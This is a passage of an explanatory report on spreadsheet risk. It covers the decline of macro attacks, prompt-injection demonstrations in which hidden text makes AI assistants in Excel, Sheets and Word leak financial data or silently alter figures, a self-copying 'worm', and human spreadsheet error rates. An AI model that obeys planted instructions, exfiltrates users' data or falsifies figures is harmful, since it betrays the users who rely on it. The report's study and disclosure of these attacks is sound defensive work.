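The episode suggests why Microsoft had preferred to ask users about macros rather than block them. A legitimate user can get past an unnecessary warning with one click, but an unnecessary block can stop a department's work until somebody finds the right setting.

The policy applies only to Office on Windows, and files that arrive through OneDrive's sync program do not receive the label. It is stricter for Excel add-ins, which add features to Excel. An add-in with macros from the internet loads disabled, and a trusted publisher's signature is not enough to enable it.

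### What happened to the attacks

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) gives the most detailed early count. Proofpoint sells email security, and the count covers malicious email campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of attachments with macros fell by about 66 percent. According to Computer Weekly, campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June.

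The period ended a month before the main release, so blocked macros can explain only a small part of the fall in VBA campaigns. Attackers probably caused most of the fall by changing their methods after the announcement. For Excel 4.0 macros, the new default was already reaching users when the count began.

A comparison of two dates can't rule out other causes, especially when a few large criminal groups send much of the malicious email. For example, the group behind the Emotet malware was probably responsible for a spike in Excel 4.0 macros in March 2022. But many groups changed methods at about the same time. At least ten groups that Proofpoint tracks started using Windows shortcut files after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 that used ISO files, which are containers for other files, started after January. That timing makes Microsoft's announcements the most likely cause.

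Campaigns that used containers or shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent over the same period. Shortcut campaigns alone rose by 1,675 percent, which suggests there were very few at the start. These percentages have different starting points from the 66 percent, so they do not show whether the total number of attacks rose or fell.

Part of the fall may also have come from attackers putting their files inside containers. Windows labelled a downloaded container as coming from the internet, but not always the workbook inside it, so the user could still get the old warning bar with its single button. Other containers held no Office file and installed the malware another way. Proofpoint had expected attackers to turn to XLL files, a kind of Excel add-in, but saw only a slight increase.

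The default led attackers to begin abandoning an attachment that had served them well since 2014, which several redesigns of the warning had not done. It made attacks less likely to succeed, whether or not a user understood the risk. People who open workbooks from the internet gained the most, while people who read email gained less because the replacement attacks also arrived by email and depended on someone opening a file.

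The attackers did not settle on one replacement. Proofpoint later reported that criminals who had used predictable methods for years were changing them rapidly, largely because of the macro block. This probably made their work more expensive, but it also made their next method harder to predict. Proofpoint has a commercial interest in describing threats as fast-changing, but its account is consistent with the earlier counts.

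By 2025, malicious emails used links four times as often as attachments, according to Proofpoint figures in ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat*. The figures cover all types of attachment, and some of the links were inside Word documents, so they are a poor measure of how many malicious workbooks people still receive.

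## Can text in a workbook turn an AI assistant against its user?

Since November 2025, researchers have shown that text planted in a workbook can lead AI assistants to send a user's figures to a stranger, or to change figures without telling the user. Microsoft could block macros because Office can detect them in a file, but it can't block text in the same way because almost every workbook contains text and an assistant has to read it to be useful.

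Three of the demonstrations come from PromptArmor, a security company that sells a service for monitoring the AI products its customers buy. Its overview of the subject, *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, ends with an advertisement for that service. Because the company profits from alarm about AI products and its demonstrations involved no real victims, the product makers' responses are a useful check on its findings.

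### Three data leaks

In all three demonstrations, a user has a workbook containing a confidential financial model and wants to compare the company's growth with the rest of its industry. The user finds a table of statistics on a website, in an email or on a shared drive, and adds it to the workbook as a second sheet. The table also contains instructions in text the same colour as the background. When the user asks the assistant to work with both sheets, it follows the instructions as if they were part of the request and makes an edit that sends the confidential figures out.

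The attacker needs no access to the workbook, because the user puts the planted text next to the confidential data and then asks the assistant to read both.

The first product was Claude for Excel, which PromptArmor tested on 18 November 2025, during the restricted preview. In *CellShock*, the user asked Claude to summarise the financial model against the industry data, with a visualisation. Claude summarised the confidential figures and wrote them into a formula whose function normally displays a picture from the web. When Excel calculated the formula, it requested a picture from the attacker's server, and the request contained revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The data left by the same route as in formula injection, except that Claude wrote the formula instead of the attacker.

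Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to an outside service. According to PromptArmor, no warning appeared because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. Like the export that Kettle's administrator opened, the workbook was trusted even though a stranger had written part of it.

Approval prompts in these products did not always show what the user was approving. In some runs, Claude accidentally removed the evidence. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that the insertion had failed, and put an ordinary chart over it. The figures had already been sent out, and the user saw a chart much like the one they had requested.

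Before this report, Anthropic had advised customers to use the product only with trusted spreadsheets. Afterward, it added a warning for formulas that can contact outside servers. PromptArmor tested the wider release on 24 November and found that the warning did not always appear. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted planted instructions much better than its predecessor, but users could still choose the older Sonnet 4.5, on which the attack still worked. The company later reported that the warning displays the whole formula.

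The June 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude for Excel* lists the functions that trigger a confirmation, but Anthropic still tells customers not to use the assistant with downloaded templates, suppliers' files, collaborative documents or imported data. This rules out a lot of office work, including some that Anthropic recommends. The page's example requests include converting imported CSV data to the user's standard format and copying the items on a PDF invoice into a template. A bookkeeper who tried the first example would be ignoring the safety advice, unless they had reason to trust the source of the data.

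The second product was Ramp Sheets, a spreadsheet with a built-in assistant from the financial software company Ramp. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a nearly identical attack, which also used a formula that contacted an outside server. Ramp's assistant inserted the formula without asking for approval, and figures from the confidential model leaked.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and sent two reminders. On 14 March, Ramp confirmed receipt and explained that the report had arrived during a change of disclosure programmes. Two days later, Ramp said it had fixed the flaw. PromptArmor reports that statement but does not describe the fix or any retest.

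The third leak was the largest. The ChatGPT add-on for Google Sheets could run scripts, the Google Sheets counterpart of Office macros, with the permissions the user had granted the add-on. In PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, the planted text led ChatGPT to run a script supplied by the attacker. The script sent out the financial model, found a link in it to a budget spreadsheet, and sent that out too. It kept following links until it had taken 12 workbooks.

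The attack worked even when the add-on was set to require the user's approval for edits. Pressing the stop button in the panel did not stop a program that had already started. Such a program could also cover the ChatGPT panel with an imitation controlled by the attacker, which could record what the user typed or ask for a password.

PromptArmor reported its findings to OpenAI on 8 May 2026, received an automated reply, wrote again on 12 and 18 May, and published on 25 May. By then, people had downloaded the add-on more than 185,000 times. A member of OpenAI's security team replied publicly on the discussion site Hacker News that the company had overlooked the report because of a gap in its process for handling such disclosures. The employee said OpenAI had since removed the model's ability to write these programs and expected this to eliminate the risk to users of the Google Sheets version.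 OpenAI also promised to review similar features in its other products.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) had called the problem "a frontier security challenge" six months before the report. Yet the July 2026 version of OpenAI's help page for the spreadsheet add-ons did not mention prompt injection. It told users to review formulas and changed cells before relying on them, which would help with an ordinary mistake but would be too late if the data had already left.

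### How realistic were the demonstrations?

One participant in the Hacker News discussion blamed the user rather than the AI model. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the user had asked the assistant to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. The objection has some force, because telling an assistant to follow a stranger's sheet makes an attack easier. But the user wanted help updating one financial model, and nobody would take that as permission to send 12 workbooks to an unknown server. The demonstration is weaker evidence about users who ask for something narrower, such as a total.

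The Claude user made a narrower request, for a summary and a visualization. The planted text suited that request because its author knew what the user would ask. A real attacker would have to guess, although a user with a table of growth statistics is fairly likely to ask for a chart.

PromptArmor does not say how many of its attempts failed, so its demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work. Ramp and OpenAI both changed their products, which is better evidence that the flaws were real. Anthropic's own testing found failures including altered financial records and leaks through formulas, web searches and file access. Anthropic described these as edge scenarios and also gave no rate.

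Neither PromptArmor nor the three makers report an attack on a real user. These products are young, and the ChatGPT add-on for Google Sheets had been available for only about a month when the report on it appeared. Attacks would also be hard to find afterwards. As of its June help page, Anthropic did not include Claude for Excel in its enterprise audit logs. Enterprise customers could send detailed records to their own systems, but customers on smaller plans had no audit facility. OpenAI makes prompts and replies available to its larger customers' compliance systems. At a small firm, an investigator might have only the workbook and the chat history in one employee's browser. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety here than it is for formula injection, where victims have had twelve years to come to light.

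### Microsoft's advisories

On 10 March 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an advisory and a fix for a related flaw involving Copilot in Excel. An attacker could use it to make Copilot's agent mode send data out without a click from the user. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero-click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a law firm's account for general readers, explains that the attacker hides a script in an Excel file and the script runs when a program processes the file.

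This was cross-site scripting, a familiar programming error in which software runs text as code for a web page. Unlike the three leaks above, it did not depend on a model wrongly treating a sentence as a request, and Microsoft could correct it with an ordinary software update. Copilot's role was to give the attacker a way to get the data out.

Microsoft rated the bug critical and at first scored it 7.5 out of 10, with no user action needed. *CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a listing by the security research firm STAR Labs, gives a score of 4.7 and lists user action as required. If the listing is right, calling the bug "zero-click" was an exaggeration. In its advisory, Microsoft recorded no attacks using the bug and considered them unlikely.

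Microsoft has also issued a CVE for prompt injection in Outlook. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that hidden instructions in an outsider's email could make Copilot put internal material into a reply to the attacker, show the wrong meeting times in a daily summary, or tell the user that the organisation was under cyberattack. The fix works only if the organisation has switched on a feature that marks emails from external senders.

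### Altered figures

The wrong meeting times are an attack on correctness, because they lead the user to act on false information. No data leaves, so blocking outside connections would not help, and there is no record of a suspicious connection to find.

In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (28 July 2026), Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who found the Outlook flaws, shows how such an attack could affect financial figures. In his example, an employee preparing a financial report in Word downloads a market analysis from a trusted website and gives it to Copilot as source material, not knowing that an attacker has tampered with it. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the company's own figures in the new report. In the demonstration, according to iTnews, Copilot halved them.

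Copilot also copies the hidden instructions into the report. When a colleague later uses the report as a source for another document, Copilot changes the figures in that document and copies the instructions again, even if the original analysis is no longer present.

A person doesn't see the instructions because they are in small white text on a white background. Copilot discards colours and text sizes before passing the document to the model, so the model receives the hidden sentences in the same plain text as the rest. The employee may not have to choose the infected document. iTnews reports that Copilot can find one while searching the employee's online storage for relevant material.

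Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A new editing mode followed on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but he succeeded with different wording the same day. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot in Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, with the even newer GPT-5.6.

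He had first planned to publish after 90 days but waited 144, and the attack still worked when he published. He withheld its wording and argued that organisations could not protect themselves from a risk they had never heard of. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, put Copilot's paid seats at 30 million. Only some of those users will draft financial documents from outside sources.

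According to iTnews, Måløy says the fixes failed because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced what the model writes. Måløy adds that a separate detector would have to be roughly as capable as the model it protected. This second point is less decisive, because a separate detector would have no power to edit the report. However, planted text might mislead the detector too, and running a second capable model on every document would be expensive.

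The demonstration used Word, so it does not show that hidden text would copy itself from one workbook to another. But altered figures are a documented risk in spreadsheets, because Anthropic's own tests of Claude for Excel produced them. They could also be harder to notice there. If an assistant halves an input, the program recalculates every total that depends on it, so the results all agree with one another. In a written report, a sales figure that Copilot has halved may disagree with a table on the next page.

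### Text that copies itself

Måløy calls his attack a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. He credits earlier work known as Morris II, in which researchers showed self-copying instructions passing between AI email assistants. He believes his attack is among the first publicly shown to spread through normal document work in a major office suite. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, described it as prompt injection upgraded to full self-replication.

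Måløy's instructions pass from one report to the next, much as 1990s macro viruses such as Laroux spread through documents that people exchanged at work. Macros can be removed or blocked, but Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) points out that the new attack needs neither macros nor traditional malware. Microsoft's 2022 default would therefore not affect it.

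The new worm would probably spread more slowly than the old viruses. A macro virus copied itself by running fixed code, whereas Måløy's instructions are copied only if the model follows them. A person must also use the infected document as source material for Copilot, since only reading it has no effect. The hidden text in Word cannot email itself as Melissa did, so it depends on colleagues to share the file.

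The damage could be worse than anything the common macro viruses did to documents. Wazzu scrambled sentences, which a reader had some chance of noticing. With hidden instructions, an attacker can specify which kind of figure a model should change and by how much, so the altered report still reads well. A company that discovered the problem months later would have to check every report derived from the first, including those where the instructions had failed to copy but the figures were already wrong.

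### Planted instructions on the open web

Imported tables often come from websites, so the number of web pages with planted instructions gives some idea of how often users might encounter them. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 collection of public pages and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Those pages belonged to 285 of the collection's 24.8 million sites.

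Most of the people who wrote the instructions were not trying to reach someone else's confidential data. Website operators had planted about 81 percent of the instructions on their own pages. Across the study's full set, which includes results from two other search services, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI program, and 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. The most common type, with about 3,500 cases, told the model to produce random numbers.

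Outsiders wrote the remaining fifth or so of the instructions in the public collection, mostly in material such as job advertisements on somebody else's site. This resembles formula injection, where a stranger also uses a field that a website provides. These examples show that people plant instructions in other organisations' data, but not that anyone has done so to target spreadsheet assistants.

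A user who copies a table by hand would leave out many of these instructions, because about 70 percent were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. An assistant that searches the web itself might receive some of those parts, depending on how the assistant's developer prepares the page.

The count is a minimum because Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and would have missed attacks worded differently. The collection also dates from the month Claude for Excel opened to its first users, before most of the products in PromptArmor's reports were available. Attackers have more reason to plant instructions for spreadsheet assistants now that more people use them.

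### Comparison with formula injection

The two attacks can arrive by the same route. PromptArmor's overview lists likely sources of planted instructions, including text fields in customer records, support tickets and job applications, and emails that a program turns into spreadsheet rows. The delivery address in Kettle's online shop could carry either attack.

An attacker who uses a formula has to know or guess which cells or spreadsheets hold the valuable data, but one who targets an AI assistant can describe the data in ordinary words and leave the model to find it. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the program collected the addresses of further workbooks from the stolen data.

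For a planted sentence to work, the victim's assistant also has to obey it, and the victim's request has to fit it. Makers replace their models every few months, and a sentence that works on one model may fail on the next, as happened when Anthropic changed the default model in Claude for Excel. This unreliability gives users only weak protection, because an attacker can put the same sentence in thousands of files with almost no effort and needs only a few successes.

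A planted sentence also differs from a planted formula in its trigger. The formula acts when someone opens the file or clicks on the cell, while the sentence does nothing until someone asks an assistant to work with the data. Suppose a supplier's price list contains hidden instructions. Ten employees open it over several months without harm because they read it themselves. The eleventh asks an assistant to compare the prices with the company's own costs, and the assistant follows the instructions and leaks the costs. By then the file has been used safely for months, so the employee has less reason to suspect it than when it arrived.

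The most important difference between risky formulas and planted instructions is that anyone can recognise a risky formula by its first character, while planted instructions can start with any character and use any vocabulary or language.

The web study shows that searching for suspicious phrases is a poor substitute. Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases produced 31,206 matches, but they confirmed only 15,387 as real instructions to a model. About half the matches were innocent, such as news articles and tutorials about prompt injection. The researchers had to consider the surrounding page to tell the two apart, even though they were looking for the most recognisable wordings. A phrase search can also miss real instructions, as Måløy showed by getting past Microsoft's first fix with new words.

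Hidden formatting is a more promising sign. PromptArmor and Måløy both concealed their instructions by matching the text color to the background, which a program can detect without interpreting the text. But people also use white text in workbooks for legitimate reasons, such as keeping intermediate calculations off a printed page. An attacker could also leave the instructions in plain black text, and they might go unnoticed in an imported table of 5,000 rows because few people read all the notes.

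PromptArmor argues that the defences built against macros do not apply to planted instructions, because the dangerous content is only text. This is true of the instructions themselves, but less so of the actions the assistant then takes. The Mark of the Web, for example, does not follow a table that the user copies into their own workbook. But in the Claude and Ramp demonstrations, the data left through a formula that contacted an outside server, and in the ChatGPT demonstration it left through a program that ran with the user's permissions. A spreadsheet maker or administrator can restrict both routes without detecting the malicious text. Those restrictions would not stop an assistant from halving a sales figure, which requires neither route and looks exactly like the edits users ask for.

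## How often do people get spreadsheets wrong, and what follows?

A sales figure can also be half its true value because somebody mistyped it or left a number out of a formula. Researchers have measured such ordinary mistakes since the 1980s. Their results are the closest thing to a baseline for judging AI assistants, although the most frequently quoted figures are not the best supported.

The cell error rate is the share of cells, usually formula cells, that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the share of spreadsheets that contain at least one error. Suppose a company has 100 workbooks with 200 formulas each, and 90 of the workbooks contain one wrong formula each. The cell error rate is 90 out of 20,000, or 0.45 percent, but 90 percent of the workbooks contain an error. A headline with the 90 percent figure can lead readers to think that people get most of their formulas wrong, when people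 at this company get more than 99 percent of them right.

### Laboratory experiments

In a typical experiment, participants build a spreadsheet to solve a written problem. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can find every error. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected such studies for many years. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average cell error rate of 3.9 percent across 14 studies, in which 967 people worked alone. Programmers make mistakes about as often. In four large collections of industry code inspections, reviewers found errors in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines.

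One task involved two kinds of wall. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on each, which makes 48 hours of labour per wall. More than half of the errors on this task were omissions, and in nearly all of those the participant had forgotten one of the three numbers. Someone who forgets the crew size gets 24 hours, even though the formula multiplies correctly and refers to the right cells.

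The average covers a wide range of error rates. On a different task, people working alone got 4.6 percent of cells wrong and groups of three got 1.0 percent wrong, according to the table of experiments in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000). On the wall task, business students with at least 250 hours of practice made errors in 1.1 percent of cells and undergraduates in 2.2 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also underestimated how often they were wrong. In one experiment, they put the chance that they had made an error at 18 percent on average, but 86 percent had made one.

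Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warn against applying laboratory rates to spreadsheets at work. One person builds a small laboratory spreadsheet quickly, and hardly anyone uses it afterwards. An organisation's workbook is usually larger, often has several authors, and stays in use long enough for somebody to notice some of its mistakes. The laboratory rate is still useful for comparison with AI, because many tests of AI models also involve one worker doing a written task with a known answer. But anyone making the comparison should state whether the human figure is for one person or a group.

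### Where the 94 percent figure comes from

Panko's 2000 survey listed seven field audits, which are inspections of spreadsheets already in use in organisations. The audits covered 367 spreadsheets, and 24 percent contained errors. That figure is low mostly because of one audit of 273 small-business tax returns, in which Britain's tax authority counted only errors large enough to require more tax and found them in 11 percent.

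From 1997 onwards, auditors examined 54 spreadsheets and found errors in 49, or 91 percent. Panko attributed the increase over earlier audits to better methods. The 54 came from the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, an auditor named Lukasik, and Butler of the British tax authority. By 2016 Panko was reporting errors in 94 percent of 85 spreadsheets. These were the original 54, one large spreadsheet that a team led by Hicks inspected in 1995, and 30 financial models that Lawrence and Lee reviewed for a consulting firm.

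| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | 1 | Not stated |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 21 | Results off by at least 5 percent |
| KPMG | 22 | 20 | "Major errors" |
| Lukasik | 2 | 2 | Not stated |
| Butler | 7 | 6 | Errors that required more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 30 | Issues raised by a reviewer |
| Total | 85 | 80 | |

The total therefore combines several definitions of an error. Powell and colleagues examined an earlier version, which also included three workbooks from an industrial firm and also came to 94 percent. Three of that version's seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven gave little or no information about how the auditors defined or looked for errors.

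That earlier version also gave an average cell error rate of 5.2 percent, which is even less reliable. Lawrence and Lee supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind it. They had reported that reviewers raised issues about 6.9 percent of unique formulas, counting a formula copied down a column only once. An issue was a point to discuss with the developer, not necessarily an error. The reviewers also examined first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. The other 13 spreadsheets have an average cell error rate of about 1.3 percent. Excluding the 30 changes the share of spreadsheets with errors much less, from 94 back to 91 percent.

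The audited spreadsheets were not a random sample. Louise Pryor, who has written about spreadsheet risk since the 2000s, points out that this could bias the result in either direction. Organisations may have sent the auditors their most important and careful work, or files they already suspected of containing errors.

The claim that 94 percent of business spreadsheets contain errors still circulates. Slashdot's *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors* attributes the figure to a study led by Pak-Lok Poon, but the summary under the headline does not call the errors critical.

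### An audit with a published method

Powell, Baker and Lawson of Dartmouth College also did their own audit, and *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) describes each step. The auditors ran two checking programs on every spreadsheet, studied a map of each sheet for cells that broke a pattern, and then inspected the remaining formulas. They found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets, which by coincidence is also 94 percent. Of 270,722 formula cells, 4,855 (1.79 percent) were wrong, and 1,711 of those were in a single workbook.

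This rate is too high for some purposes because the auditors counted hard-coding as an error. Hard-coding means typing a number into a formula when it should be in a cell of its own. For example, a formula that multiplies prices by 1.2 to add a 20 percent tax gives the correct result until the tax rate changes. Leaving out the 2,111 cells counted as wrong for hard-coding lowers the rate to about 1 percent.

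The auditors may also have missed errors. They were students and recent graduates who could not question the people who had built the spreadsheets. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, while the audits in Panko's 94 percent total took several days per spreadsheet. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that the Dartmouth method missed errors, especially those that checking software cannot find. The best-documented error rate for spreadsheets at work is 1 to 2 percent of formula cells, but the true rate could be higher.

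The Dartmouth and laboratory rates also measure slightly different things. Panko's cell error rate counts only original errors, while the Dartmouth auditors counted every cell that contained a wrong formula, including copies. An AI assistant's error rate can be compared with either number only if its errors are counted in the same way.

### From wrong cells to wrong spreadsheets

A small cell error rate can produce a large share of faulty spreadsheets, and the link is a short calculation. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *e* of being right. Suppose the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong formula does not make another more or less likely. The probability that all *n* formulas are right is then 1 − *e* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *e*)^*n*. The probability of at least one error is what remains:

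1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

Pryor worked this out for an error rate of 1 percent of unique formulas. With 150 formulas, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 22 percent, which leaves a 78 percent chance of at least one error. With 350 formulas the chance of an error is 97 percent. The same calculation gives these results for other rates:

| Cell error rate | 25 formulas | 150 formulas | 350 formulas |
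|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 30% |
| 1% | 22% | 78% | 97% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

A person or an AI model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 3,300 formulas to have a 90 percent chance of getting all 350 formulas in a workbook right.

Spreadsheet errors are not independent, most obviously because people copy formulas. If the first formula in a column is wrong, its copies are usually wrong too. In the Dartmouth audit, each mistake affected about 10 cells on average. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, but one of the checking programs counted only 105 unique ones. If 1 percent of formulas are wrong, at least one error is almost certain among 1,294 independent formulas, but the chance is 65 percent among 105. This is why Pryor counted unique formulas. That method also requires an error rate for unique formulas, and the 1.79 percent figure is not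 such a rate.

Errors also cluster in particular workbooks, because some people and organisations are more careful than others. Suppose half of a company's workbooks have no errors, the other half have an error rate of 2 percent, and each contains 150 unique formulas. The average error rate is 1 percent, so the calculation gives 78 percent as the share of workbooks with an error. The true share is about 48 percent, because none of the first half and 95 percent of the second half contain at least one. For a given average error rate, clustering always lowers the share of workbooks with an error.

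Pryor found her results reasonably consistent with the field audits. That agreement only weakly supports the calculation, because she had assumed the 1 percent figure and the audits used several definitions of an error. But the calculation does explain how people can get nearly every formula right and still make errors in most of their spreadsheets.

### What the errors changed

An error does not always change a spreadsheet's important results. Powell, Lawson and Baker's *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) reports a second audit, which measured the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. This time the researchers discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 were errors, fewer than a third, which is another reason to doubt a cell error rate based on Lawrence and Lee's reviews.

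Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets (64 percent) had at least one confirmed error, far below the 94 percent in the first audit. The researchers ignored most hard-coding this time, and the developers could explain formulas that looked wrong to an outsider. The developers had also volunteered and picked which spreadsheet to submit, so the sample may have been better than average.

Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any number. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but the right cell happened to contain the same value. Such an error can stay harmless for years and then produce a wrong result when someone updates one of the two cells. Of the 66 errors whose effect could be expressed as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10 percent and four changed it by more than 100 percent. The largest error exceeded $100 million.

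Some of the worst spreadsheets were used for important work. A major financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions in taxes were complex and error-prone, while a medical practice's staff rota, where a mistake would have meant an awkward shift, was nearly perfect. At one small consulting company, the researchers found no errors in the five spreadsheets they audited. In another organisation, two spreadsheets had no errors and two others had 22 and 44. An average cell error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a particular workbook contains.

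Some developers already knew about their errors. They told the researchers that a formula wasn't quite right but gave the right answer, or that nobody used the result any more. An AI assistant that reuses such a workbook would lack this information unless somebody had written it down.

### 121 public failures

Audits miss most of the consequences outside the file, such as a payment to the wrong person. The main public record of these is a list of "horror stories" that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has kept for two decades. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) cleaned and extended the list and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. They used ChatGPT to generate the first groupings, then checked each case and refined the categories themselves.

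| Category | 1995–2009 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or logic error | 2 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 35 |
| Data entry | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Data handling, such as copying or sorting | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Hidden or embedded data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Poor control or overdependence | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Size limits and automatic conversion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
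| Deliberate manipulation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Confusing design | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unclassified | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong file shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken links | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Security attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 36 | 27 | 42 | 121 |

Mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling account for 71 of the incidents and occur in every period. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain. The fund had to withdraw a dividend it had promised shareholders. In 2026 Sutter County, California, received about $105 million in education money instead of $25 million because one row had shifted in the state's Excel file. The county noticed and returned the extra $80 million.

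Another 32 incidents are in categories that do not require a wrong calculation: hidden data, sharing the wrong file, size limits and conversions, poor control, and security attacks. In 2023, for example, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a public information request with a spreadsheet in which one sheet listed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff. Comparing a workbook's results with the correct answers would not reveal this kind of problem.

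Hidden data had the clearest rise, from one case before 2010 to eight since 2020, and from 6 to 19 percent of all incidents. Organisations may be releasing more workbooks, or the press may have become more interested in data breaches. Four of the eight cases came from a later round of collection, which covered reports from mid-2024 onwards. Trends in this list need caution. For example, recorded formula errors fell from 14 in 2010–14 to 8 in 2020–26, but that doesn't prove that people now write better formulas.

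The list cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use or how many failures stayed private. It averages about four incidents a year worldwide. Enron alone had 9,120 spreadsheets with more than 20 million formula cells, according to an analysis that Panko cites. If 1 percent of those cells had errors, about 200,000 would have been wrong. Almost none of the world's spreadsheet errors become news, and the few that do are usually expensive or embarrassing.

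Using the list to compare mistakes with attacks would be equally misleading. It contains 71 ordinary mistakes and one attack, an Excel file from 2016 that delivered the BlackEnergy malware. Yet Microsoft counted just under 8,000 macro infections on one day in December 2014. The list's ratio reflects who compiled it, because the interest group collects stories about spreadsheet risk, mostly from the press, while security companies count attacks in their own systems, including many that do little harm.

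The harm in these cases depended more on how the spreadsheet was used than on the kind of mistake. An arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already in trouble. Snyder County, Pennsylvania, made a similar kind of error and found about $330,000 in unexpected revenue when it fixed the mistake. Thorne and Collins therefore recommend basing the amount of checking on the decision that depends on the spreadsheet, whatever the spreadsheet's size.

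### Four cases

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $1.5 trillion, lost about $92 million because somebody entered a wrong date in the calculation of its benchmark, the mix of investments it has to follow. The error left the fund with slightly too much money in American bonds, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Ingram's *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million*. Mein-MMO's *A company loses 80 million euros due to a small error*, a third-hand account, says the employee typed 1 December instead of 1 November. The Supervisory Council of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, recorded the error as a material breach of the fund's mandate. Starling Insights' *How Norges Handles Mistakes* (2024) traces the story to a report on the fund's culture by the anthropologist Tone Danielsen.

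The loss was less than a hundredth of one percent of the fund. Every formula could have been correct, so an audit of formulas would not have caught the mistake. Powell and colleagues found that most spreadsheets do not document where their data came from, which leaves an auditor no practical way to check it. Wrong input data made up only 6 of the 483 separate mistakes in their first audit, while data entry cases made up 19 of the 121 public failures, so the audits probably undercount this kind of error.

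In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90 percent of its annual output. Governments cited the finding to justify spending cuts. Herndon and colleagues later obtained the spreadsheet and found that the formula for an average left out five countries. Thorne and Collins count this as an ordinary formula error, though critics also disputed other parts of the method. A formula whose range stops too early still produces a plausible average, and readers of the published result cannot see which rows it covers.

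In 2022 a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet with hidden rows exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghans who had applied for resettlement, some of whom could have been killed if the wrong people found them. The case involved no wrong numbers. A court order stopped the press from reporting the breach, or the order itself, for nearly two years. Meanwhile the government ran a secret resettlement programme, with reported costs ranging from hundreds of millions to billions of pounds.

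Spreadsheet programs automatically interpret some text as other kinds of data, which is why the product code =20+15 changed and why Excel turned gene symbols such as SEPT1 into dates. In 2016 researchers analysed 35,175 Excel files published alongside scientific papers and found converted gene names throughout the literature. The scientists had typed or imported the correct symbols, but Excel's default setting caused the same error in laboratories that had no contact with one another. In 2020 the body that names human genes renamed some of them to avoid the conversion, but a follow-up study found the errors still appearing.

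## How accurate are AI assistants at spreadsheet work?

Researchers test AI assistants much as they tested people in the laboratory, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of written tasks with known answers. By late 2026, the best published scores on four spreadsheet benchmarks ranged from 16 to 94 percent, mostly because the tasks and the definition of a pass differ between benchmarks.

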